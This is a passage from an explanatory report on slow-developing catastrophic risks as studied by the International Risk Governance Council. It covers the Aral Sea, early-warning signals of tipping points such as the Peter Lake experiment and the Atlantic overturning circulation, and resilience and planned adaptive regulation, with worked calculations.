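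The fishery comes closer to the definition. A fish species can tolerate rising salt for years and then fail to breed within a few seasons, so a gradual change in the water caused an abrupt fall in the catch. But the collapse was partly reversible. In 2005 Kazakhstan completed a dam that holds the water of the Syr Darya in the small northern part of the lake. The water there rose and became less salty, and fishermen were soon landing thousands of tonnes a year again. The much larger southern part kept shrinking.

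The Aral Sea fits the definition least well on the requirement that the risk be hard to discern. The shore retreated by tens of kilometres and left fishing ports in the desert. Soviet planners expected the lake to shrink, and some of them thought the cotton was worth more than the fish. They gave less weight to the damage on land, where wind blew salt and farm chemicals off the dry lake bed. AP-PLAT, an information service on adapting to climate change in Asia and the Pacific, reports substantially more illness and death among mothers and infants in the regions beside the lake, Karakalpakstan in Uzbekistan and Kyzylorda in Kazakhstan. It lists pesticides, other pollution and mineral-laden water as possible causes. This is an association, and these regions are also poor, so it is uncertain how much of the harm came from the lake's shrinking.

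The Aral Sea is therefore a strong example of loss but a much weaker example of a hidden threshold. The chapter *Aral Sea Demise as a Dry Run for Climate Change* (2012) draws from it a "law of delayed response", by which societies respond more slowly than their surroundings deteriorate. This law describes the case better than the idea that the danger was hidden. The people who decided how much water to take upstream gained from the cotton, while people downstream lost their work and perhaps their health. Under the Venice usage, the end of the fishery was a catastrophe regardless of anyone's opinion. Under the later definition, somebody has to weigh the losses on the shore against the income from cotton, and the planners who made that comparison in the 1960s found the result acceptable.

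### Are such risks inevitable?

According to IRGC, Fisher reasons that SDCRs are inevitable because the potential for them is "built into the very fabric of our complex socio-political-economic world". But the potential for an event does not by itself make it inevitable. A dry forest has the potential to burn, but whether it burns this year depends on sparks, wind and fire crews.

The claim about potential has a respectable basis. Fisher traces it to the mathematics of networks and cites the ecologist Robert May, who asked in 1972 whether a large complex system would be stable. May imagined a system of S parts. Any two parts affect each other with probability C, and the typical strength of an effect is σ, measured against each part's own tendency to settle down after a disturbance. If the links are random, a large system is almost certainly stable when

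σ × √(S × C) < 1

and almost certainly unstable when the left side exceeds 1. Take σ = 0.2 and C = 0.25. With 81 parts the left side is 0.9, and a small disturbance dies away. With 121 parts it is 1.1, and the disturbance grows. Nothing about any single part has changed. The system has only become larger.

May's condition supports the worry about growing and tightly linked economies, but it does not show that every complex system must collapse, because real networks are not random. Fisher points out that evolution has weeded out unstable arrangements in living organisms, which are extremely complex yet often stable for a long time. The condition also offers a way to prevent trouble, since weaker or fewer links bring its left side back below 1.

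Fisher's historical example is Rome. He follows the American historian Joseph Tainter, who argued that the empire had become so complex that small disturbances could bring it down, and cites an estimate that the city lost 75% of its population in five decades. But Fisher chose Rome because it collapsed, so the example doesn't show how often complex societies do. Rome was also large and complex for centuries before it fell, and an explanation of the collapse has to account for those centuries.

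By 2018 the Council had softened the claim slightly. Its guidelines on systemic risk cite the 2013 analysis for the view that such collapses are "largely inevitable" and often foreseeable. Fisher wrote that year that every complex adaptive network contains the possibility of a sudden transition. A claim of possibility is easier to defend, but it gives governments much less guidance.

### What inevitability somewhere implies for prevention here

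Suppose all the same that some collapse somewhere is certain. It does not follow that preventing a particular one is futile. Imagine 20 fisheries, each with a 2% chance of collapse in any year, and assume that they do not affect one another. With p for the yearly chance, n for the number of fisheries and T for the number of years, the chance of at least one collapse is

1 − (1 − p)^(n × T)

Over 30 years, the chance that at least one of the 20 fisheries collapses is above 99.99%. Any particular fishery has a 45% chance of collapsing, and on average about nine of the 20 will collapse.

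Now suppose that better quotas halve each fishery's yearly chance of collapse to 1%. Each fishery's chance of collapsing over the whole period falls to 26%, and the average number of collapses falls from nine to about five. The chance of at least one collapse is almost unchanged at 99.8%, so someone who judged the policy by whether collapses still occurred would call it a failure, even though it saved about four fisheries on average.

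The weak point of this example is that it assumes the fisheries are independent, while Fisher is mainly concerned with linked systems. Links can strengthen the case for prevention, since stopping the first failure may also stop others. They can also weaken it. Foresters who put out every small fire let dead wood accumulate until a large fire is unstoppable, and a government that rescues every failing bank may encourage the others to take bigger risks. Interventions also have unforeseen effects. Fisher describes a scheme in Wales that treated people in a mental health crisis at home instead of in hospital. Staff moved to the new crisis teams and left gaps elsewhere, and the least experienced workers ended up caring for some of the neediest patients. These are good reasons for a government to choose preventive measures carefully and monitor their effects, but not to stop looking for them.

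Fisher did not draw the fatalistic conclusion himself. At an IRGC meeting in Zurich he had met Anders Sandberg of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and the two later wrote about how to choose under the threat of catastrophe. Under one rule, maximin, people pick the option whose worst outcome is the least bad. Under another, maxipok, they pick the option with the best chance of an acceptable outcome. If the worst outcome is ruin whatever anyone does, maximin gives no reason to make an effort. Fisher and Sandberg (2022) remark in *A safe governance space for humanity* that one could read it as advice to "start partying as if there were no tomorrow". Maxipok still favours action, because effort can make ruin less likely even when nothing can rule it out.

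Fisher and Sandberg see some merit in maximin for lesser catastrophes, provided that people know enough to compare the worst cases reliably. Otherwise, they turn to the precautionary principle, which in its usual forms holds that a lack of proof is no reason to put off protection against serious harm. This principle applies to most SDCRs, because the position of the threshold is normally unknown.

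### How far people can see them coming

Risks defined as hard to discern can still be "often foreseeable" if foreseeing means knowing that something will happen without knowing when. Anyone who knew how much water the irrigation canals would take could have worked out the eventual size of the Aral Sea with a short calculation. The year the fishery would fail was much harder to predict, because it depended on how each species coped with salt.

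Fisher's 2018 account is gloomier than the Council's phrase. He writes that the signs of a coming collapse usually became obvious only when it was too late to act. One statistical measure of the financial markets had been rising before the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, but researchers recognised the rise only afterwards. He is not hopeful that clear signals prompt action either, and cites climate change, where policymakers were slow to take seriously what had become "blindingly obvious to scientists".

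The ball in its valley gives an observer something to measure, because the valley flattens before the ball rolls out. Fisher also uses the physicist Per Bak's sandpile, which accounts for some of his pessimism. Someone drops grains onto the pile one at a time until one starts a slide. The slide may be a trickle or the whole pile, and there seems to be no way of knowing which before that grain falls. Fisher compares this to the banks. Some had failed before with only local damage, but Lehman's failure spread through the whole financial system. He concedes that real heaps, such as the waste tips of coal mines, do not necessarily behave like Bak's model. Whether a warning is possible at all may therefore depend on which picture fits a given system, which is seldom known in advance. The next section explains the statistical signals that follow from the ball picture.

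### Resilience as the best answer, or the only one

The concept note's argument for resilience is that if people cannot avert a collapse, it makes sense to prepare to live through it. IRGC specifies structures "able to respond and adapt rapidly to sudden change". But by Fisher's count, the literature has more than 70 definitions of resilience, ranging from a system's ability to return to its earlier state to its ability to adapt or transform itself when a shock is extreme and unfamiliar.

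The strength of the Council's claim that resilience is the only answer depends on what resilience means. If it means recovering well from disturbances, building it helps prevent regime shifts, because disturbances seldom push a resilient system into a new state. The claim then includes much of what other people call prevention. If resilience means adapting to the new state, the claim is more definite and more contestable, since it implies that governments should often put their effort into what comes after the shift. The Council's wording leans towards this second meaning.

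Fisher's example is a city on a river delta. It can build infrastructure to cope with extreme rain, which aims to preserve the city as it is, or it can build in ways that follow the natural movement of water, which accepts some change. Both may be worth doing, but their costs differ, and a city has to start either one years ahead. Adaptation also has limits. The fishing towns on the Aral Sea had few ways to adapt, and many people left.

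Fisher's later account contains the best evidence against "often the only way". He points out that scientists have controlled a tipping point in freshwater lakes, which are relatively simple systems, and he takes the Montreal Protocol as proof that governments can deal with a predictable danger. He credits the protocol's success to the substitutes and trade sanctions, to compelling evidence, and to powerful countries, which recognised an immediate threat that outweighed national interests.

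Fisher accepts the explanation that the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 on greenhouse gases failed because the United States did not recognise such a threat. The US Senate had resolved that the country should not join any such treaty that left developing countries without commitments or would seriously harm the American economy. A government can check Fisher's conditions before it gives up on prevention. However, they come from one success and one failure, and ozone loss, which has no apparent tipping point, was an easier case than an SDCR.

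### From the concept note to policy

According to IRGC, the concept note ends by outlining a framework that governments could use to handle such risks more robustly. Fisher also suggested political and social strategies for bringing science and policy closer together, and argued that success would require crossing the traditional boundaries between administrations.

A slow-developing risk would place particular demands on each of the four phases of the Council's 2005 framework. In pre-assessment, somebody has to look for dangers that nobody is complaining about yet, for example by writing scenarios of how a region might change, and has to define the system broadly enough. For the Aral Sea, that meant the whole basin of both rivers, because a study of the lake alone would have left out cotton farming. Appraisal has to estimate how close the system is to a threshold, which may not be clear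 from the current damage. In evaluation, a judgement that a risk is tolerable needs a date, because it may be right for a lake with 14 grams of salt per litre and wrong for one with 20. Management has to include measures, decided in advance, for the period after a transition.

Fisher later argued, similarly, that any institution dealing with these risks must be able to spot warning signs in time to act, move fast when change threatens, and decide in advance how to divide its money between preserving the present state and adapting to a new one. In 2017 he proposed a global insurance body that would collect premiums from member countries, advise them and help finance joint projects to reduce risk. Insurers are used to pricing events that may never happen, which suits the problem. But he admitted that the existing industry was no model, because it sells policies a year at a time and tends to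 react to disasters after they occur. A body that planned further ahead would still have to estimate the chance of unprecedented collapses, and Fisher himself holds that linked risks are largely unpredictable.

The participants at Rüschlikon met the same difficulty when they discussed evidence. According to IRGC, their questions included how policy can rest on evidence and provide certainty when science finds that there is "no evidence of evidence", and whether realistic and fair solutions exist. The workshop emphasised scientific modelling and the use of science to "identify, rationalise, and communicate justifiable choices". The word "rationalise" is a little worrying, because it can also describe a ministry using a model to defend a choice it has already made.

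According to IRGC, the participants ended the meeting with two questions for further research. They asked what kinds of quantitative model can represent how an SDCR develops, and what kinds of institution can work well with such models while staying flexible and adaptive. Better models would not settle the second question. The water balance of the Aral Sea could be worked out in one line of arithmetic, but the ministries that expanded the irrigation had little reason to act on the answer.

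## Early-warning signals and how far they can be trusted

The Council's 2013 concept note described some of the mathematics that ecologists and climate scientists had been developing for about a decade to measure how far a system's valley has flattened. In 2009, *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, by Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, gathered evidence that lakes, climates and brains may all show similar statistical signs as they near a tipping point. If so, a government could learn that a system was becoming fragile without fully understanding how it works.

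### Why recovery slows near a tipping point

Take the toy equation from the first section, dx/dt = h + x − x³, and suppose that a small disturbance moves the ball a distance y from its resting place x₀. As long as y is small, the ball returns at a speed proportional to y:

dy/dt = −r × y, with r = 3x₀² − 1

The recovery rate is r. After a time t, a fraction exp(−r × t) of the disturbance is left, so a larger r means a faster return. The table shows how r changes as the outside condition h rises.

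| h | Resting place | Recovery rate r | Time for half of a small nudge to fade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 2 | 0.35 |
| 0.3 | −0.79 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| 0.38 | −0.63 | 0.19 | 3.6 |
| 0.385 | −0.58 | 0 | no recovery |

Between h = 0 and h = 0.3 the resting place moves only slightly, but the recovery rate falls by more than half. Physicists call this critical slowing down. According to *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes, 2026), the idea came from the physics of magnets, and Wissel later applied it to systems with tipping points.

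Scheffer and his colleagues use an even simpler equation, dx/dt = c(x − p)(x − q), where p is the ball's resting place and q is the hilltop. The recovery rate is c(q − p), which is exactly proportional to the distance between the two. In more realistic models the rate isn't exactly proportional to that distance, but it still falls steadily as the valley shrinks. In the earlier toy equation, the distance fell from 1 to 0.45 and the rate fell almost proportionally, from 2 to 0.86.

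The most direct test would be to give the system a small push and time its recovery. A very small push is safe, and similar experiments on lasers and squid nerve fibres have confirmed that recovery slows near a tipping point. Researchers cannot routinely do this with a fishery or an ocean current, so they rely on natural disturbances.

### From slow recovery to larger swings

Suppose that somebody measures the system at regular intervals Δt and that a random shock hits it between one measurement and the next. Let x(n) be its distance from the resting place at the nth measurement. Then

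x(n+1) = a × x(n) + noise, with a = exp(−r × Δt)

A fraction a of the old disturbance survives until the next measurement, and a fresh shock with standard deviation s comes on top. Two results follow. First, the correlation between each measurement and the next, called the lag-1 autocorrelation, equals a. Second, because the new shock has nothing to do with the old state, the variance V at the next measurement is a² × V + s². Once the system has settled down, V no longer changes from one measurement to the next, so

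V = s² / (1 − a²)

| Recovery rate per step | Autocorrelation a | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 1.16 s² |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 1.58 s² |
| 0.2 | 0.82 | 3.03 s² |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 5.5 s² |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 10.5 s² |

When the recovery rate falls from 1 to 0.1, the autocorrelation rises from 0.37 to 0.90 and the variance from 1.16 s² to 5.5 s². The effects of the shocks pile up because the system hasn't recovered from the last few when the next one arrives, even though the shocks are no stronger.

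However, most of the increase in variance comes late. The first halving of the recovery rate, from 1 to 0.5, raises the variance by only 37%. Detecting that halving from the autocorrelation, a, means telling 0.37 from 0.61. An estimate of a from N measurements has a typical error of about √((1 − a²)/N), so with 30 measurements before the change and 30 after it, the difference is only about as large as its error. Making the difference twice the error takes roughly 105 measurements in each period, which is seven months of daily measurements in all, or more than two centuries of yearly ones. Extra measurements help much less if they come from measuring a slow system more often, because measurements taken close together largely repeat one another.

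Some signals have causes other than slowing down. As the hilltop approaches, the slope on that side of the valley becomes gentler, so the system lingers there and its fluctuations become lopsided (skewed). Strong shocks may push the system back and forth between two regimes before it settles in the new one, a pattern researchers call flickering. Spatial patterns can change too. In models of dry grassland, the vegetation forms a maze of strips and then breaks up into spots before it disappears.

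Scheffer and colleagues also cite an analysis that found rising autocorrelation before all eight abrupt climate shifts it examined, including the one that left Antarctica under ice about 34 million years ago. In at least one study, the variance of the brain's electrical activity rose minutes before an epileptic seizure. These cases are suggestive, but in all of them researchers already knew that a shift had occurred and where in the record to look.

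### The experiment on Peter Lake

In *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*, Carpenter, Cole and colleagues (2011) deliberately caused a shift and watched for the signals. They worked on two small neighbouring lakes, Peter and Paul. Seekell (2023), whose dissertation was on the experiment, places the lakes in Michigan's Upper Peninsula, but a University of Wisconsin–Madison press release puts them in northern Wisconsin.

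In Peter Lake, small fish ate the zooplankton, the tiny animals that graze on algae. The lake had only 39 adult largemouth bass, which eat small fish. In Paul Lake, bass already dominated. The researchers expected that adding bass to Peter Lake would reduce the number of small fish, allowing larger zooplankton to thrive and eat more algae, and making the lake much like Paul Lake. Ecologists call such a chain of effects a trophic cascade, and the researchers treat it as a type of regime shift.

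Researchers added 12 bass to one of two lakes in July 2008, 15 in June 2009 and 15 more that July. The bass bred, and by late August 2009 the lake held about 1,280 young ones. The small fish crowded together near the shore and their numbers fell. By the middle of August 2010, the two lakes had similar numbers of small fish and similar amounts of zooplankton and algae.

The team looked for warnings in chlorophyll, the green pigment that indicates how much algae is in the water. Floating sensors measured it every five minutes. For each day, the researchers calculated the main signals from the previous 28 daily values and compared the two lakes. For most of July 2009, the recovery rate in Peter Lake was close to zero and the autocorrelation was close to one. Variance was high for most of 2009 and early 2010, and slow fluctuations had gained strength relative to fast ones. Paul Lake, which had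 the same weather, showed no sign of an outside shock. The signals appeared more than a year before the shift was complete, in a part of the food web several steps from the bass.

But that year is measured to the end of the shift, and the food web was already changing when the signals appeared. The young bass that later ate most of the small fish had hatched that same summer. A manager who wanted to stop the shift might have had much less than a year, or might already have been too late. Carpenter and colleagues did not test whether removing the bass at that point would have restored the old food web.

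The researchers also describe their conditions as ideal. They drove the change slowly, measured often, had an untouched lake for comparison and knew that a shift was coming. The university's release, *Scientists detect early warning signal for ecosystem collapse*, is therefore too generous in calling the result "a validated statistical early warning system", though it does warn that the method needs intense and continuous monitoring, which may not be practical for every threatened ecosystem. The experiment shows that a real ecosystem can produce these signals, but a single pair of lakes cannot show how often others will.

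### Missed alarms

Early-warning signals depend on the system approaching the threshold gradually. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (Hastings, Petrovskii and colleagues, 2026) describes two other ways a system can tip.

The first is through random shocks. In the toy landscape at h = 0, the recovery rate stays at 2 until a push carries the ball over the hilltop, so a scientist watching for slowing down would see nothing unusual.

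The second route is fast change. Suppose the ball rests at 0 and the hilltop is at −1. The whole landscape then slides 1.5 to the right without changing shape, which puts the valley bottom at 1.5 and the hilltop at 0.5. If the landscape slides slowly, the ball stays in its valley and moves with it. If it slides suddenly, the ball is still at 0, on the wrong side of the hilltop, and rolls away to the left. The valley is as steep as before, so again there is no slowing down to detect. Hastings and colleagues consider this route highly relevant to climate change, which many scientists believe is too fast for ecosystems to keep up with.

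Some systems may give the opposite signal. If the hilltop moves closer while the valley floor stays steep, the system can recover faster as it approaches the threshold, and its variance and autocorrelation fall. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes cite theoretical work with this result. An observer who expected recovery to slow near the threshold would conclude that the system was becoming safer.

A signal can also arrive too late. According to the IRGC's 2018 guidelines, large changes in these indicators often come only once a shift is under way and unstoppable. But Hastings and colleagues note that ecosystems can move slowly near a tipping point. A system that has already crossed its threshold may take a long time to leave its old state, and quick action during that time could still rescue it.

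### False alarms and the choice of cases

Slowing down also occurs in systems that never jump. Consider the equation

dx/dt = h − x³

For each value of h, the system has one resting place, the cube root of h, where the recovery rate is 3x². If h falls gradually from 1 to −1, the recovery rate drops from 3 to 0 and then climbs back to 3. The ball moves from 1 to −1 without a jump, and it returns the same way if h rises again. The low recovery rate correctly signals that the system is unusually sensitive near h = 0, but there is no second regime and no hysteresis. A government that spent heavily to stay away from the "threshold" would be guarding against getting stuck in a regime that doesn't exist.

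The way researchers choose their cases can also produce false confidence in a signal. Suppose a fish population's resilience never changes, but an unlucky run of bad years pushes it past its tipping point. In the record of those last years, each state resembles the one before it more closely than usual, much as it would under slowing down. A researcher who studies only populations that collapsed may therefore find the signal repeatedly, even if none of them had lost resilience beforehand. Judging how reliable the signal is requires counting how often it appears in systems that did not collapse.

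In *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023) tested five families of warning methods on long plankton records from nine lakes around the world. They first classified the changes in each lake's algae and zooplankton. Only four of the 18 cases looked like critical transitions, although several others contained abrupt changes. They then compared the methods' results on 44 series that led up to a critical transition and 242 that did not.

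The best family of methods analysed many species together and added new data as they came in. It classified 59% of cases correctly with monthly data and 71% with yearly data, where guessing would give 50%. The uncertainty ranges, 38–77% and 47–87%, both include 50%. The classic method, which slides a fixed window along the record of one species, classified 29% correctly with yearly data. These results were something like a best case, since the researchers had first chosen the ways of cleaning the data that worked best on lakes that did tip.

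A high detection rate can mislead, as a machine-learning model in the same study shows. One version detected 92% of the transitions in monthly data but correctly recognised only 20% of the cases without one. Applied to a set with 44 transitions and 242 other series, it would raise about 40 correct alarms and 194 false ones. Only 17% of its alarms would be right, compared with 15% if series were picked at random. The researchers had not adjusted the model to each lake, so it could probably do better. But adjusting it requires knowledge of the particular system, and generic signals were supposed to work without that knowledge.

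The results from these nine lakes conflict with the more favourable picture in *Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems* (Dakos, Boulton and colleagues, 2024), where most early warnings performed positively in most of the case studies reviewed. Both findings can be true, because a review counts the studies that researchers chose to carry out and publish, and many of those concern systems already suspected of tipping. O'Brien and colleagues included quiet periods and used monthly and yearly averages, which are much coarser than the daily data from Peter Lake. Their conditions are closer to those of an official who watches an ordinary lake, with ordinary data and no knowledge of whether it will tip. O'Brien and colleagues recommend measuring the loss of stability directly instead of trying to predict critical transitions, since any loss of stability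 is worth knowing about.

### The Atlantic overturning circulation

The Atlantic meridional overturning circulation is a system of currents that carries warm, salty water north near the surface. In the far north the water cools, sinks and flows back south at depth. The circulation partly sustains itself, because the salt it brings north makes the water there dense enough to sink. Rain and melting ice dilute this water, and past some threshold the circulation might collapse and stay collapsed, which would cool northern Europe considerably and shift the tropical rain belts. The Planetary Security Initiative (2025) lists the circulation with the Greenland ice sheet and the Amazon rainforest among the parts of the Earth system that may flip between stable states.

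Scientists have measured the circulation continuously across the Atlantic only since 2004, which is far too short a record for this purpose, so they use the surface temperature of the northern Atlantic as a stand-in, with records going back to 1870. In 2021 the climate physicist Niklas Boers found signs of weakening stability in eight indices of this kind, based on temperature and salinity. Two years later Peter Ditlevsen and Susanne Ditlevsen, of the University of Copenhagen, fitted the temperature record to an equation much like the toy one, in which the outside condition moves steadily towards its threshold, and extended the trend forward. They estimated that the circulation would collapse around the middle of this century if emissions continued on their current path, with a 95% range from 2025 to 2095.

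A small error in the measured recovery rate can move the forecast date of a tipping point by decades. Near a tipping point of this type, the square of the recovery rate falls in a straight line if the outside condition changes steadily. Suppose, as an invented example, that the rate was 1 in 1920 and 0.7 in 2000. Its square fell from 1 to 0.49 in 80 years, and at that pace it reaches zero around 2077. An error of 0.1 is small for data of this kind, but if the rate in 2000 was really 0.6, the date is 2045, and if it was 0.8, the date is 2142.

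In 2024 Maya Ben-Yami and three colleagues, including Boers, argued that nobody could reliably predict a tipping time from such records. The predictions assume a straight-line approach to the threshold, and the temperature of one patch of sea may not represent the whole circulation. The measurements have also changed, from scattered ship readings in the 19th century to satellites that now cover the whole ocean, and researchers fill the gaps in the older data with estimates. When the team varied the assumptions and the data sets, the predicted dates ranged from 2050 to 8065.

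The simple model shows how better instruments can produce a false warning. Take a system with a steady recovery rate of 1 and s = 1, so that its variance is 1.16. If early instruments add random errors with a variance of 1, the measured autocorrelation is 0.37 × 1.16/2.16, or 0.20. As the errors disappear, it rises to 0.37, although the sea itself has not changed. The measured variance falls from 2.16 to 1.16, so requiring both signals to rise together helps avoid this mistake. However, filling gaps in the data with estimates can distort both signals.

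Research in 2025 did not settle the matter. Jens Terhaar and two colleagues estimated the circulation's strength from the heat passing between ocean and air, and found no decline since the 1960s. In climate models, they also found that surface temperature was a poor indicator of the circulation's strength, which weakens the basis of the 2023 estimate. Jonathan Baker and colleagues simulated extreme warming or extreme inflows of fresh water in 34 climate models, and the circulation weakened in all of them but did not collapse completely. But Sybren Drijfhout and colleagues examined model runs extending beyond 2100 and found that the northern part of the circulation shut down in many of them, mostly with high emissions. Some scientists also suspect that climate models make the circulation too stable.

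The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) said in 2021, with medium confidence, that the circulation would not collapse abruptly before 2100. According to Hastings and colleagues, the IPCC's next assessment, still in preparation in 2026, will have a new chapter on tipping points. The circulation was still running in 2026, but this is hardly evidence against the Ditlevsens' estimate, since their range had only just begun. The signs of weakening stability are a reason to take the risk seriously and to measure the ocean better, but the date is too uncertain to plan around. A government that treated 2057 or any other year as a deadline could be far too early or far too late.

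### Markets and societies

Scheffer and colleagues found mixed evidence for financial markets, where some crashes follow a rise in volatility and others follow unusual calm. In a falling market, returns on different shares tend to become more correlated, as neighbouring parts of a physical system do near a transition. The researchers also note that, unlike in lakes, a reliable pattern can disappear once it is discovered, because traders profit from it and their trading removes it.

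In 2016 the ecologist Vishwesha Guttal and three colleagues looked for slowing down in stock indices before major crashes. Volatility had risen, but autocorrelation had not. In the simple model, slowing down raises both, so larger shocks explain the result better than a flattening valley does. They concluded that these crashes were probably not critical transitions, though rising volatility could still signal danger.

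Sean Downey and two colleagues (2016) found more favourable evidence in population estimates for early farming societies in Europe, which grew quickly and then collapsed. In seven of nine regions, both variance and autocorrelation rose before the collapse. But the researchers studied populations that had collapsed, which raises the selection problem again, and archaeologists infer population sizes from the number of dated remains.

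Modern societies have better data, but the records are too short. With quarterly figures on growth or employment, 105 measurements take more than 26 years, and the comparison needs two such periods. Few economies keep the same industries, laws and statistical definitions for half a century. It is also uncertain whether most social systems have two stable states. In a system without them, a slower recovery need not mean that a collapse is coming.

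People, unlike fish, also react to warnings. If a regulator announced that a bank was close to a tipping point, depositors would withdraw their money and could cause its collapse. IRGC noted more generally that a false alarm may lead a government to intervene and trigger a shift that would not otherwise have happened, and that a missed alarm may leave it with an illusion of control.

### Ordinary warning systems

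Most of what governments and companies call early warning does not rely on slowing down. To warn of a flood, a hydrologist measures the height of the river upstream and uses her knowledge of how the channel carries water to work out when it will reach the town. She needs to know the hazard, its cause and the level at which it does damage. The statistical signals are meant for cases where these are unknown, and they are based more on how the system fluctuates than on the level it has reached.

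IRGC's 2018 guidelines discuss both kinds and a third that relies on human judgement. In horizon scanning, experts look systematically for early signs of change, including at the margins of their fields, then filter them by how badly the change could hurt the organisation and how much time is left. Without the filter, they would soon have more signs than anyone could study. IRGC also recommends checking whether several independent signals point the same way, because any one of them may be noise. It regards the statistical signals as a complement to this work.

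When people understand the mechanism, an ordinary indicator is usually better than a statistical signal. In the Aral Sea, a salt measurement and a list of what each fish species could tolerate would have given a clearer warning than any calculation of variance. In the Barents Sea, managers now watch the number of young herring for the same reason. IRGC cites a study of land turning to desert in which the slowing-down indicators missed a known shift, and suggests that grass cover is a more suitable measure. Statistical signals are most useful for a system that is poorly understood but closely measured, which is an unusual combination.

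Good indicators do not guarantee a response. IRGC's example is Cape Town, which in January 2018 expected to become the first major city to run out of water. Forecasters had warned of this for years and the reservoirs had been visibly falling for months, but according to IRGC the authorities had taken few formal steps and residents had not cut their use by much. IRGC was writing during the crisis, and the city did not run out of water. In February it limited each resident to 50 litres a day, water use dropped sharply, and the winter rains refilled the reservoirs. Part of the improvement was luck with the weather, but the warning also became more effective once the city had attached a date and a ration to it. A rule that set the trigger and the response in advance could have brought the ration in earlier.

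## Adapting rules as evidence arrives: resilience and planned regulation, 2015 to 2017

Cape Town's authorities had good indicators but no rule linking those indicators to a response. From 2015, the Council worked on this gap. Anjali Nursimulu's 2015 report reviewed how institutions can handle slow-developing catastrophic risks. IRGC's *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2016) records a conference in London that January, where regulators, academics and companies discussed how to write rules that change as evidence arrives.

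### What the 2015 report added

Fisher's concept note had only outlined what governments might do. Nursimulu's review has one part each on evaluating, managing and governing SDCRs, and the Council reused several of the review's points in its 2018 guidelines.

In discussing evaluation, IRGC cites her on how regime shifts can cascade. One driver, such as a warmer climate, may push several systems towards their thresholds together, or a shift in one system may change the conditions in another. An assessor who studies one lake or one bank at a time can therefore miss part of the danger.

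Her most useful addition concerns management. A risk that builds up slowly gives people time to intervene, and the guidelines list three factors that determine how much warning they need. The first is what drives the risk. Cutting fishing quotas in time can avert a collapse in less than a decade, but if the cause is building along the shore where the fish breed, restoring the shoreline takes about four decades to work. The second is managerial inertia, the time people need to agree and begin. The third is how much the system varies and how slowly it responds, which affects how early anyone can tell a real signal from noise.

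Leaving aside the third factor, the sum is simple:

warning needed = time to decide + time for the measure to work

Suppose a ministry takes five years to agree on a measure, lower quotas take eight years to work, and restoring the shoreline takes 40. The ministry then needs 13 years' warning of overfishing and 45 years' warning of shoreline damage. With 20 years' warning, it could cut catches in time but not restore the shore. Detecting the statistical signals can take centuries of yearly data, so a ministry facing a slow driver will usually have to act on what it knows of the mechanism.

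On governance, IRGC cites Nursimulu's view that a strategy needs supportive organisational, technical and cultural conditions. This is hard to dispute, but it does not specify what a ministry should change.

### Resilience as a policy

Resilience is the capacity to absorb a shock, recover and adapt. It becomes a policy when someone funds measures to build it. These include keeping buffers, such as spare capital, stocks or power stations, and maintaining diversity so that one fault does not disable everything at once. Looser connections stop a failure from spreading, and a capacity to reorganise lets people change how they work when the old way is no longer possible.

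Insurers' experience provides some evidence that buffers help. Trevor Maynard of Lloyd's, the London insurance market, told the 2016 conference that Hurricane Andrew had bankrupted a number of insurers in 1992. The industry then took scientific models of catastrophes more seriously and used them to decide how much capital to hold. Hurricane Katrina cost insurers about 80 billion dollars in 2005, but very few failed. The buffers protected the insurers but not New Orleans, where the flood walls broke. Well over a thousand people died in the storm and its aftermath.

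Resilience usually reduces efficiency. Suppose a hospital buys a drug from one supplier for 100 a year. The supplier fails in 5% of years, and each failure costs the hospital 200, so the average yearly cost is 110. Using two suppliers raises the price to 104, but either can fill the whole order if the other fails. If each fails independently in 5% of years, both fail in 0.25% of years, and the average cost drops to 104.5. If a failure cost only 60, one supplier would be cheaper on average, at 103 against 104.15, and a hospital that used two would be paying extra for safety.

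The benefit also depends on real diversity. If half of each supplier's failures come from a factory that serves both, the average cost with two suppliers is about 109.1, and most of the saving is lost. Looser connections have drawbacks too. Two linked regions can share one reserve power station, but if they cut the link to stop blackouts from spreading, each needs its own.

The 2018 guidelines take three kinds of resilience from a study of companies. Structural resilience, which consists of spare capacity, separate modules and diversity, helps a company endure more stress but not adapt to new conditions. Integrative resilience comes from understanding how the company depends on others and building trust with them. Transformative resilience is the ability to become a different kind of company when the old business can no longer survive. A government that says it is "building resilience" should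 say which kind, because a larger stockpile, for example, will not help a town whose industry has disappeared.

According to the guidelines, resilience is difficult to measure before a shock occurs, so a government can claim for years to have built it without anyone being able to prove otherwise. Some political scientists, including Jonathan Joseph in 2013, have also argued that governments use talk of resilience to pass responsibility to individuals and communities. This criticism is strongest when somebody controls the cause of the harm. Nobody can prevent an earthquake, so strong buildings and trained rescuers are the right response. But the Aral Sea shrank because ministries diverted its water for irrigation, and telling the fishing towns to be resilient would not have stopped them.

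IRGC's position on resilience varied. The 2013 note called it the best and often the only way to cope. According to IRGC's *Annual Report 2015*, the Council told a congress of risk analysts in Singapore that resilience was one of several strategies, a protective one for unknown or highly uncertain risks. The 2018 guidelines again called it the "best and often only" way, but noted that resilience is not free. The 2015 position is the easiest to defend, because it keeps prevention among the strategies. Other supporters of resilience treat prevention as part of it. The Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Resilience is critical for navigating accelerating risk* counts avoiding tipping points among the benefits of resilient systems.

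### Planned adaptive regulation

Regulators often have to write a rule before they understand the risk. IRGC's *A short introduction to 'Planned Adaptive Regulation'* (2015) uses that term only when, from early in a rule's design, the regulator commits to re-evaluating the rule periodically and possibly changing it, and sets up a way to collect new information for those re-evaluations. Unplanned changes to a rule do not qualify, and neither does a law that expires on a fixed date while nobody studies its effects. Lawrence McCray, Kenneth Oye and Arthur Petersen surveyed American health, safety and environmental rules in 2010 and found only five programmes that tried to do both.

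Such a rule has five working parts:

- A first rule, which the regulator adopts on incomplete evidence.
- A baseline, meaning a measurement of conditions before the rule takes effect. Without one, nobody can tell later whether the rule changed anything.
- Monitoring, which includes paying for research on what the regulator doesn't know.
- A review date, or a trigger, meaning a measured level at which somebody must act.
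- Authority to revise, which some body must hold in law.

Morgan and colleagues describe the Council's work on synthetic biology, the engineering of living organisms, in similar terms. They expected the first attempts to govern the field to rest on incorrect assumptions.

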